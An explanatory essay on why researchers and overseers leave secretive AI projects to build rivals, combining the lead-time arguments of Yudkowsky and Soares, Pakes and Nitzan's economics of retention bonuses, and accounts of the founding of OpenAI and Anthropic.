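# Insider defection from secretive AI projects: why researchers and overseers leave to build rivals

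## What is insider defection, and why would it worry a secretive AI project?

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had recently left his post as vice president of research at OpenAI, founded a competitor, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff. The two companies now sell similar AI models.

Insider defection means leaving an AI project, or a body that oversees one, to build or join a competing AI project using what one learned inside. Anyone with non-public knowledge of the project can defect, including researchers, managers, board members, outside auditors and government evaluators. The word implies no moral judgment. Some defectors want money, while others think the old project is dangerous and hope to do better. Either way, the old project faces a rival that exists sooner, or works better, than it would have without them.

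Insider defection is most serious for a secretive project, meaning one that withholds its methods, results or existence from outsiders. A defector can take knowledge that an open project would already have shared. A secretive project cannot avoid this risk, because anyone who knows enough to build the system, or to check it properly, also knows much of what a rival would need to build another.

### Job changes, leaks, whistleblowing and espionage

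A departure counts as defection only if inside knowledge goes into a competing system. Miles Brundage made an ordinary job change when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he went to work on AI policy in the nonprofit sector and had no plan to build a competing system.

In a leak, information gets out, but nobody has to leave the project or build anything. OpenAI cited a leak as its main reason for firing the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He had shown a planning memo to outside researchers, and says he removed the confidential parts first.

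Whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public, but they don't build a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was fairly close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) and was not ready for what would follow. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks. Some people who leave publicly disclose less. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving.

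Finally, a spy serves an outside power and usually stays in the job. The physicist Klaus Fuchs kept working on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, while he passed its designs to the Soviet Union.

Insider defection is hard to separate from an ordinary job change. Fortune (2026) reported that several researchers left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, in January 2026, and that some of them went to OpenAI. People who move between two companies making the same kind of model remember what they learned, and nobody, including them, can say with confidence which of their later ideas began in the old employer's unpublished work. Strictly speaking, a fair share of the hiring among AI companies is probably a weak form of defection. It becomes serious when people at the old project know something important that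 the rest of the field does not.

### What a leaver can carry

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most valuable thing anyone could take, because whoever has them can run the model without repeating the work of building it. They are also the easiest to guard, because they are files, usually very large ones, and a project can encrypt them, log every access and keep them on machines with no outside connection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists weight theft among the crises that call for a detailed response plan, along with threats of military action and internal power grabs, but does not list a researcher resigning to start a competitor.

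Code is harder to protect than weights because it takes up far less room, and an engineer who has worked on it for years can rewrite much of it from memory. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) therefore asks for security that covers the code and any other information from which someone could recreate the code within about a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the document in November 2017, and his colleague Rob Bensinger posted it, lightly edited, in 2022.

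The document grades a project's security by level. The lowest level requires only that strangers cannot wander through the building. The next requires the project to encrypt its material and the staff in its secret section to sign non-disclosure agreements. The level that Yudkowsky calls adequate requires government-style clearance checks for every member, guards, and a server room cut off from outside networks, so that even a major government would need unusual effort to steal the work quietly.

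These measures mostly stop people from taking things out of the building. They do little about someone who leaves without taking anything. A commenter using the name Ofer wrote under the Yudkowsky document that, however good the secrecy and security, researchers may still quit and use what they have learned to join a competing effort or start their own AGI company.

Some of what such people know is tacit knowledge, the know-how that no file fully records, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong or which of forty settings matters. Security systems cannot stop them from leaving with it. The project can limit what each person learns through compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their work requires, but it cannot take back what someone already knows. A non-disclosure agreement forbids the leaver to pass the knowledge on, and it probably deters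 some people. To enforce it, however, the project would have to show a court what the secret was and where the rival used it, which a project that hides its existence could hardly do.

Knowledge of which paths failed is even harder to police. Suppose a team spent eight months on a design that never worked. A former member who steers a new company away from that design saves it eight months and leaves almost no evidence, because the company never tries the design. American trade-secret law can in principle cover such negative knowledge, but its misuse is difficult to prove.

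A project also holds the knowledge that something works. Contracts and vaults cannot protect this knowledge for long, since the project reveals it as soon as it uses its system in public. The standard example is Hiroshima. In the discussion under *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a December 2013 forum post about secret AI projects, one commenter called the Manhattan Project a strategic failure because it had helped the Soviet Union so much in building its own bomb. Another thought that people greatly exaggerate the role of the spies. In this commenter's view, the spies sped up the Soviet programme, but the Soviets could have built the bomb on their own and would have fared about as well knowing only that the American bomb had gone off. The two commenters disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviets, and a defector likewise saves a rival time.

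Yudkowsky expected that if the key ideas and architectural lessons escaped from a careful project, others could build a dangerous system with 10% as much labour, and in less time. He gave no derivation, so the number is best read as one person's guess. Still, it shows that he places much of a project's value in ideas that a few people can remember.

### Why a careful developer wants a long lead

A project's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor. Companies want a lead for commercial reasons, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, wanted one for safety. Their reasoning explains why a group with no interest in profit might still fear losing a researcher.

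Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to add a good deal of time to AGI development, because the first developers will keep running into problems that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system. Unless the careful group starts far ahead, a less careful group that skips this work will build AGI first, which Soares and Yudkowsky expect to be fatal for everyone. In the introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Soares therefore calls for a developer that is highly safety-conscious, can hope for a lead of more than a year, based in part on unpublished ideas, and keeps its secrets well enough not to lose that lead at once.

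Soares wrote the list in July 2017 and published it later. It follows an imaginary company, DeepAI, that could have its system improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences. The team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks along forbidden lines, but finds that it cannot read the system's thoughts. It wants the system to ask its operators questions, and spends many months making those questions answerable by a human. It also spends many months trying to separate the system's tangled insides into parts that engineers can examine one at a time. Two or three such delays in a row are enough to use up a year, though Soares warns that the list is narrow, made up of the first things that came to mind on a particular day, and that the real trouble would start earlier.

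In the scenario Yudkowsky thinks most likely, the project spends at least twelve months with a system it cannot yet use safely. During that time, anyone who obtained a copy of the code could cause a catastrophe by removing the safeguards and running the system at full power.

There are several objections to this argument. Yudkowsky reports that people in research groups often reply that someone else will probably publish a similar idea six months later anyway. If so, a defector can shorten the project's lead by only about six months. Yudkowsky disagrees, and the dispute depends on how fast the rest of the field rediscovers ideas, which neither side can easily measure while those ideas are secret. A lead is also temporary, so it is useful only to a group with a plan for what comes next. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that even a handful of cooperating projects could stop someone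 else from building AGI three months or two years after them. And a project may have little lead to protect. Fortune noted in January 2026 that young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had built models competitive with those of the three leading Western developers.

To illustrate how one departure can affect a project that does have a lead, suppose the project will finish its system in six months and its nearest competitor will finish a year after that. The project plans to use nine months of its twelve-month lead for safety work before it uses the system. The whole effort will have taken 24 months, 15 of them on approaches that failed.

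Now suppose a senior researcher leaves and founds a company. Raising money, hiring and getting hardware take four months. Building takes another nine, because the founder skips the 15 months of failures. The new company finishes 13 months after the departure, seven months after the old project. The lead has dropped from twelve months to seven, and a safety programme that had three months to spare is now two months short.

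The result depends heavily on when the researcher leaves and where they go. If the same person had left on the day the project finished, the new company would have needed another 13 months, the existing competitor would still have come second, and the lead would have stayed at 12 months. Joining the existing competitor six months before the project finishes does more damage. If half of that competitor's remaining 18 months of work would have gone into approaches the newcomer knows to be hopeless, it finishes in nine months, and the lead falls to three. With stolen weights, the lead could shrink to the few weeks it takes to set up machines and run the model. If Yudkowsky's 10% held for calendar time as well as for labour, the founder's nine months of building would become 2.4, and the new company would finish less than two weeks behind the project. Calendar time seldom falls in proportion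 to labour, though, because hardware has to arrive and training runs cannot be sped up much.

### The early debate about building AI in private

This worry predates all the companies named so far. Until 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. It said then that it hoped to build a "Friendly AI", one that reliably acts for the good of humanity, and to keep secret any advance that might help others build an unfriendly one. From about 2011 to 2013, people on the forum LessWrong and related sites argued over whether a small charity should try this.

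One participant listed what could go wrong even with a capable team. The researchers might accidentally create an unfriendly AI, either while experimenting or through an error in their theory, or they might start an arms race. Their advances might also leak and let less careful people build what the institute was trying to prevent. Someone on the institute's side replied that talent mattered less than motives, rationality and culture. The respondent hoped to monitor who joined the team and what information they saw, and mentioned background checks. In a satirical dialogue from the same period, the institute tells a donor that it has trained high-school students because it found no researchers it could trust.

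The institute had no single view on secrecy. Early in 2013 one of its representatives wrote that it decided case by case whether to publish, and that nobody should expect its design to be ahead of other people's. That October, in a meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI or on producing research for everyone to use. Yudkowsky had said earlier in the meeting that the work need not happen at MIRI, but that it had to happen in a project with far more concern for safety than any he could see. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to some random AGI project at the last minute. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic eight years later, was also at the meeting and was sceptical that safety had to shape every component from the lowest level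 up.

Relying on a single trusted team to do the work raised the question of how far to trust it. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategic analysis from those years, lists as an open question how anyone could be sure that a Friendly AI team would be altruistic. *The Need for Human Friendliness* guessed at a 15% chance that a successful MIRI would end with its leaders ruling the world, and considered constant recording of the researchers, lie detectors and mutual checks within a large team. A reply to that post discussed outside inspection and pointed out that the inspector would also have to be trusted not to use the insights gained to start a competing project.

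*Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed using the threat of defection against unsafe AI projects. Researchers would pledge to fight such projects from within, if necessary by going public, so that managers could never fully rely on their staff. A commenter objected that leakers would trouble safe projects as well. The post replied that an ethical insider would expose the unsafe projects and protect the safer ones, but this works only if insiders can tell which kind they are in. Those who leave to build a rival have generally decided which kind theirs is, and they may be wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar judgement in 2017, when he wrote that to get a serious contender out of OpenAI he would probably start by taking the researchers who passed screening and founding a separate organisation with them.

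Whether an insider becomes a competitor depends on their motive, their knowledge and their means to build, above all money, computing hardware and colleagues. An insider may have some of these and lack others. A board member may be angry enough to leave but know too little to help build a rival, while an engineer who could rebuild the system from memory may be content to stay. Even plenty of money may not be enough. Murati's company raised about $2 billion in July 2025, the largest seed round Silicon Valley had seen, but within six months it was losing researchers to the company she had left.

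## When does it pay a researcher to leave and build a rival?

Money is the easiest motive for defection to analyse, and economists studied it long before AI companies existed. In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, Pakes and Nitzan (1982; journal version 1983) asked how a firm should pay a scientist who could use what they learned on a project in a rival enterprise. In their model, the scientist's decision can depend more on whether anyone else has the secret than on how valuable it is.

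### The scientist's three options

The model has two periods. In the first, an entrepreneur with an idea hires a scientist to develop it, and at the end both know how well it worked. In the second, the firm sells the result. By then the scientist knows at least as much about it as the management, and copying the information costs almost nothing.

Four quantities matter:

- f is the net revenue that the firm earns in the second period if no rival appears.
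- α (alpha) is the share of that revenue that the firm loses if the scientist founds a rival, so the loss is αf.
- c is the cost of setting up the rival, including advertising and the expense of getting round the firm's patents.
- r is the revenue that the rival takes from third parties, meaning other companies that sell something similar.

At the end of the first period, the scientist can stay and collect a retention bonus, found or join a rival, or take an unrelated job at the going wage. Every option pays at least the going wage, so that wage doesn't affect the choice, and the gains and bonuses below are amounts above it. Pakes and Nitzan assume that the scientist picks the option with the highest expected pay.

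### When only the firm and the scientist know

Suppose first that nobody else has the knowledge, so r is zero. A scientist who founds a rival takes αf from the old firm and spends c on set-up, for a gain of αf − c. Because c is never negative, the scientist cannot gain more than the firm loses, and a bonus between αf − c and αf leaves both better off than a split.

Suppose the firm's revenue is f = $100 million, a scientist who leaves would take a share α = 0.4 of it, and setting up a rival costs c = $15 million. If the scientist leaves, the firm keeps $60 million and the scientist gains 40 − 15 = $25 million. If the firm instead pays the scientist a $30 million bonus to stay, it keeps $70 million. Both are better off because nobody spends $15 million setting up a second company. In practice, they would probably lose more than that by splitting, because competing on price would pass some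 of the revenue to customers.

Pakes and Nitzan recommend paying the bonus as a stock option, which lets a scientist who stays buy a share α of the firm for the price c. In the example, the scientist buys 40% of the firm, worth 40, for 15. This yields a gain of 25, exactly what starting a rival would have brought. Unlike a fixed sum, the option rises in value with the gain from leaving. If the project turns out twice as well and f is 200, leaving brings 65, so a fixed bonus of 30 is no longer enough, but the option is now worth 65 too.

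The firm can also recover the bonus in advance by paying a lower starting wage. Suppose the going wage is 20 per period and the project has an even chance of earning 100 or nothing. The option to leave is then worth 12.5 on average, and a scientist who understands this will accept a starting wage of 7.5. Over the two periods they expect to earn 40, the same as anywhere else. Pakes and Nitzan therefore conclude that the threat of defection need not reduce either the firm's profit or the amount of research it pays for, a result they call somewhat surprising.

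That conclusion fails when the stakes are very large. If success would bring 1,000 instead of 100, the scientist could gain 385 by leaving, and the bonus needed to prevent it is worth 192.5 on average. To recover all of that, the firm would have to charge the scientist 172.5 to take the job, which law and custom rule out. The firm's best option is then to pay the lowest starting wage it can, plus the full bonus. The scientist stays, but keeping them costs the firm a good part of its profit. A leading AI project is probably in this position, since the possible gains are huge and nobody pays to work there.

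### When competitors are close behind

Other companies may get the knowledge by studying the product, reading patents or finishing a similar project. A new rival can then take customers from them as well as from the old firm, and the scientist's gain rises to αf − c + r. The old firm still loses αf, so it should pay at most that much to prevent the departure. The scientist leaves if αf − c + r > αf, which simplifies to r > c. This condition no longer includes the value of the project or the damage to the old firm.

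| Revenue taken from third parties (r) | Scientist's gain from leaving | Most the firm should pay | Joint total after a split (100 without one) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40 | 85 | Stays |
| 10 | 35 | 40 | 95 | Stays |
| 30 | 55 | 40 | 115 | Leaves |

When r is 30, the firm would have to spend 55 to avoid losing 40. It does better to let the scientist go, which leaves the two with 15 more in total than if the scientist had stayed. Founding a rival must also beat taking an unrelated job, which requires αf − c + r to be above zero. Whenever the rival takes revenue from the old firm, r > c guarantees this. The extra condition matters only if the new company would raise the old firm's revenue, which Pakes and Nitzan allow for.

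They go further and argue that, other things being equal, a firm should prefer an industry that scientists can easily leave. People who expect a chance to found a company will accept lower starting wages, so the employer shares in the gain. This again assumes that starting wages can fall as far as necessary. An employer that paid the full market rate would have no wage savings to offset the loss of its best researcher.

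A project may also produce a discovery that has little to do with its purpose. The scientist then leaves if the discovery would be worth more in a new company than inside the firm, even after the cost of setting the company up. Such accidents are common enough to matter. According to a history of the chemical company Du Pont cited by Pakes and Nitzan, two of nine major innovations from the company's own laboratory, including Teflon, came from research accidents.

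For AI, the model implies that a secretive project with a long lead and no close competitor can afford to pay its researchers to stay. Anything a defector earns would come out of the project's own revenue, so the project would always lose more than the defector would gain. If a new AI company would instead take 100 in revenue evenly from ten laboratories of equal size, the founder's old employer would lose only 10. The employer should not pay enough to stop the new company unless it would cost at least 90 to set up. Joining an existing competitor is easier still, because that company has already paid for its hardware and c is close to zero.

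A project can therefore become less able to keep people as its lead shrinks, even if it pays them just as much. A developer that wants its lead for safety, as Yudkowsky and Soares did, has reason to pay more than its revenue alone would justify. If it counts the danger from a new rival as a further loss of 50, it would pay up to 90 in the example, and could keep even the scientist who stands to gain 55 by leaving.

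### What AI companies pay

Nobody outside an AI company can measure α or r, and no lone secret project has published its payroll, so reported pay is only a loose test of the model. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 people (Fortune 2026, using Wall Street Journal figures), or about $6 billion in total. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at 46.2% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for 18 technology companies before they went public. In August 2025 OpenAI added one-time bonuses for some research and engineering staff, of up to several million dollars each according to Calcalist.

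The model is consistent with paying in equity, but not with paying so many people. Pakes and Nitzan say that most people on a research project never learn much that would help a rival, so the calculation can usually ignore all but one or two of them. The number may be larger in AI, though not by much. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring war, quotes a headhunter who thinks that about 200 people in all of China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. An average of $1.5 million across 4,000 employees must therefore be mostly for something other than keeping secrets. The investor Jason Calacanis said on a podcast that a new computer science graduate was offered $40 million in equity over four years. The story, reported in 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), is second-hand, but if it is true, the employer was bidding for talent, since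 a new graduate has no secrets to take to a rival.

The timing of the payments fits the model less well. In the model, the bonus works because a scientist who leaves does not get it. But OpenAI has dropped the six months that new staff had to wait before any of their equity vested, or became theirs to keep, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. This helps with recruiting, since a newcomer risks less by joining, but it also lets people leave sooner with some of their equity.

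Vested shares do little to keep anyone from leaving. In early 2026 Anthropic prepared to let staff sell some of their shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares* reports that some buyers could not get as many shares as they wanted because current and former employees preferred to wait for the company to go public. Former employees could wait just as well as current ones. Vested shares do give a leaver a reason not to harm the old company, but it is usually a weak one. In the worked example, a scientist who owned 1% of the firm would lose 0.4 by founding a rival and gain 25.

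Competitors also bid for researchers. In the summer of 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. Mann thought such sums were cheap compared with the value these people create. The essay explains the prices much as Pakes and Nitzan would, by what the buyer stands to lose if a competitor hires the person instead. It adds that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, so even a $100 million offer is small by comparison.

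This money has not stopped people from leaving. By one count in the same essay, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That is roughly what the model predicts for a crowded field, where someone outside can often justify paying more than the current employer. But competing offers cannot be the only factor, because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in the same market.

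Jeff Dean is the closest match to a scientist whom the firm should let go. He was the chief scientist of Google's AI work and left in August 2026, after 27 years, taking three other senior researchers with him to found Discovery Loop, a company for automating science and engineering. According to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), Google tried hard to keep them, and when that failed it planned to buy a stake in the new company and supply its cloud computing. Buying a stake after a researcher leaves is an easier way for the old employer to share in the gain than cutting the researcher's starting wage decades earlier.

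Even so, money may not explain the departure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than a trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion) in market value on the news. Share prices overreact, but if the departure cost Alphabet even a tenth of that, it could have paid each of the four more than $3 billion to stay and still come out ahead. The founders said that any fundamental change inside a big company has to overcome a lot of inertia, and that they wanted to build something different.

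### What the model leaves out

The arithmetic can also include motives other than money. If the scientist in the first example would give up 20 to run their own laboratory, leaving is worth 45 to them, while the firm's limit is still 40. A researcher who thinks the employer is dangerous may value leaving much more. Loyalty to a mission can also make people cheaper to keep, whereas people who joined for the money will leave if a rival offers more. This may be why Dario Amodei has reportedly warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people join for the money (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

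People also misjudge their prospects. If the scientist believes that a rival would take 60% of the old firm's revenue when it would actually take 40%, they expect to gain 45 and turn down a bonus of 40, but end up with only 25. The firm is left with 60 either way. Pakes and Nitzan mention in a note that either side may miscalculate, but they do not pursue it. In another note, they observe that an entrepreneur could hire more cheaply by exaggerating the project's prospects to a scientist with no other source of information. They assume that employers will mostly avoid this, because later recruits would not believe someone who had cheated before.

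Secretive projects have the most to gain from buying loyalty, but they may find it hardest to make a believable offer. The stock option works only if the scientist can tell what the shares are worth, and Pakes and Nitzan assume that the stock market provides a reasonable estimate. A project that hides its existence has no share price, so its staff must take management's word for what their shares are worth and cannot ask outsiders for a second opinion.

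The model also assumes that the firm knows what the scientist has discovered. Anton and Yao (1995), in *Start-ups, Spin-offs, and Internal Projects*, studied an employee who makes a significant discovery and has told no one. The employee has to reveal the idea to ask for a reward, and where the law gives little protection, the firm may then use it without paying. Some employees will therefore leave without revealing the invention, even though it would have earned more inside the firm. In other cases, the firm has good reason to pay the employee a substantial sum to avoid facing a new competitor.

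In *A General Theory of Employee Entrepreneurship* (2018), Ganco, Kaul and Raffiee credit Pakes and Nitzan, as well as Anton and Yao, with this fear of losing an idea by disclosing it. The fear fits Anton and Yao's analysis much better, because Pakes and Nitzan's firm and scientist have a contract before any discovery is made. Anton and Yao assume that the idea exists only in the inventor's head, which is often true of AI researchers' ideas. But their analysis covers only inventions that need little start-up capital, and training a leading model needs a great deal.

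Some firms cannot pay enough to keep their employees. Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation*, used US Census records and found that financial distress substantially increases the number of employees who leave to start companies, especially in high technology and services. Founders who left distressed firms had earned higher wages than typical founders, and their companies grew larger, paid better and survived longer. The effect was smaller in states that enforce noncompete agreements. A small charity or an early start-up could easily be in financial distress, but the richest AI companies are not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

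Risk discourages researchers from leaving. The scientist in Pakes and Nitzan's model values a one-in-ten chance of 250 as much as a certain 25, but few people with a well-paid job would. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) argue in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* that for high earners, the appeal of founding a company depends heavily on how soon it will have a first product, because founders' cash pay rises substantially after that. A rival that needs several years of research before it can sell anything should be less tempting, unless investors will pay its founders well from the start.

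When the stakes are winner-take-all, a firm with a lone project can still keep its scientist by paying a bonus, but the bonus is very expensive. If the project earns 100 and a rival could take 95% of that revenue, the scientist would gain 80 by leaving and the firm would lose 95. The firm would therefore have to give the scientist at least four-fifths of everything the project earns. And if people want control over a very powerful system, or a place in history, the firm may have no way to divide it.

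The problem is more serious when several scientists could each found a rival. In a note, Pakes and Nitzan advise paying each of them more than that person could possibly gain from a rival, and recovering the cost through lower starting wages. If starting wages cannot fall, this quickly becomes unaffordable. For example, if two scientists could each gain 25 by founding the same company, the firm must pay 50 to prevent a loss of 40. Scientists who could succeed only as a team are cheaper to keep, because they would share a single gain of 25. But after one person has left and paid the set-up cost, colleagues can follow without paying it again.

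### Why firms let people go

Later economists asked why firms so often fail to develop their employees' ideas. In one sample of fast-growing private companies, 71% of the founders had copied or adapted an idea from an earlier job.

Hellmann (2007), in *When Do Employees Become Entrepreneurs?*, suggests that a firm may turn down even profitable ideas to keep employees focused on their assigned work. Employees neglect that work when they explore new ideas, and more of them will explore if the firm makes a habit of developing what they find. Those who have an idea anyway must take it elsewhere, including some who would have preferred to develop it inside the firm.

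The firm's response depends on how easy it is to start a company. When it is hard, employees stick to their work. As it gets easier, some begin to leave, and in Hellmann's 2003 draft they leave when the firm's main business looks weak. When it is very easy, the firm can no longer hold people to their assigned tasks and begins to back their ventures itself. If a new company would reduce the firm's existing profits, the firm may instead pay the employee to shelve the idea. Departures can also lead to more departures, because investors settle where there are many founders and make it easier for the next employee to leave. Hellmann had in mind employees who stumble on ideas outside their assigned work, so the theory applies better to an AI researcher whose employer wants products than to one hired to pursue the idea they would leave with.

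An idea may also suit a new company better. In *Optimal Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups*, established firms let go of projects that do not fit their existing assets, and may even give the inventor the rights. Bankman and Gilson, two law professors, explain why a firm does not outbid investors for every idea its staff have. If it paid separately for each discovery, researchers would treat their results as private property and stop sharing them with colleagues. The firm therefore sets its rewards at a level that keeps most people and accepts that a few will leave. A loss of sharing would hurt an AI laboratory badly, since its researchers depend on each other's unpublished results.

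The few who leave despite high pay may be the ones whose loss hurts the employer most. Using US Census data on law firms and other legal services, Campbell, Ganco and colleagues found in *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012) that high earners were less likely to leave than low earners. Those who did leave, however, were more likely to found a new firm than to join an existing one, which did the old employer more harm. Carnahan, Agarwal and Campbell (2012) found a similar pattern at firms with wide gaps in pay, where the best performers seldom left but tended to start companies when they did. We would expect this pattern if high pay keeps most people from leaving, because the only people who turn down a very large bonus are those with an even better prospect.

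High pay may also fail to keep people when the employer's reputation suffers. The University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* describes a study of top executives in which the better paid were less likely to leave after a colleague did. But after a blow to the company's reputation, they were more likely to leave than their lower-paid peers, because they had their own reputations to protect and could easily find another job.

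## Which motives have led AI researchers to leave and found competitors?

Most founders of the well-known AI start-ups already had well-paid jobs, and some took a large pay cut to leave them. OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of their reasons because co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, and the case brought out private emails and sworn testimony. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jury decided Musk had sued too late. It therefore never ruled on whose version of events was true.

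### OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Elon Musk was an early investor, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), and Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints the message.

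Musk's fear centred on Hassabis. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page. At the trial, Musk complained that Page had called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

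Altman had never worked for Google, and most of OpenAI's first recruits came from universities or other companies. The clearest defector was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a deposition in which Musk said that Page, Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk when Sutskever left.

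Money was mostly a reason for OpenAI's founding team to work elsewhere. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a "massive" counteroffer. OpenAI raised the team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other bids. The team also received some Y Combinator stock, but Facebook had verbally offered one member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year.

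Within two years, OpenAI's founders had the same fear about one another. In 2017 they were planning a for-profit company to pay for hardware, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start. He wrote that his control would fall quickly, to about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, did not believe he would give it up. They told him the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to make one possible for Musk instead. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and why he cared so much about becoming chief executive.

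Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. He had earlier told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They had disagreed, arguing that a company really on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI says he left because he could not get full control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, while Musk presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission. Each was describing a competitor in court, so the emails from 2017, which were not written for a jury, are better evidence. They suggest that the main motive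 was distrust of whoever would control AGI, along with some personal ambition. PC Gamer quotes an undated note from the court papers, of uncertain authorship, whose writer thought it better for the group "to become increasingly kings of this industry".

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a few other colleagues. Their new company, Anthropic, soon had 15 to 20 employees, who met on Zoom and, once a week, in a San Francisco park.

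Dario Amodei has given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. In 2023 he said he had wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports that on a podcast he emphasised differences of approach and his belief in scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. In a June 2026 interview covered by Business Today (2026), he asked why anyone should argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

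Of these motives, scaling is the least convincing explanation for the split, because Amodei had largely won that argument. OpenAI gave him 50–60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, a language model about 100 times the size of the one before. According to Kantrowitz in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei lacked control over when OpenAI released its models, how it used them, whom it employed and how it presented itself to the world. Clark recalled that the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views and the other half working.

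Amodei's private notes from the period also record a specific grievance. OpenAI's charter had a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another careful project and help it if that project came close to AGI first. During negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he does not remember this. The New Yorker published the story in April 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes it at length.

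Relations worsened after that. According to the notes, Altman told the Amodeis months later that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying anything, and Altman then denied making the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". Dario Amodei concluded in writing that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, found plenty of evidence for the official story about safety, but also evidence of slights and struggles over credit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, which summarises her account, Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the language models and felt overlooked when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Amodei and Brockman had also disagreed about whether OpenAI could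 one day sell AGI to governments, an idea Amodei found completely unacceptable. Some colleagues suspected that Amodei was using his concern for safety to take over the company.

These explanations are compatible. Someone who already feels slighted will probably be quicker to decide that the boss is dishonest, and a boss who breaks a safety promise also slights the person who asked for it. But the notes give only one side of the quarrel. The merger provision is the strongest evidence in them, because it concerned a written contract and had little to do with Amodei's own standing.

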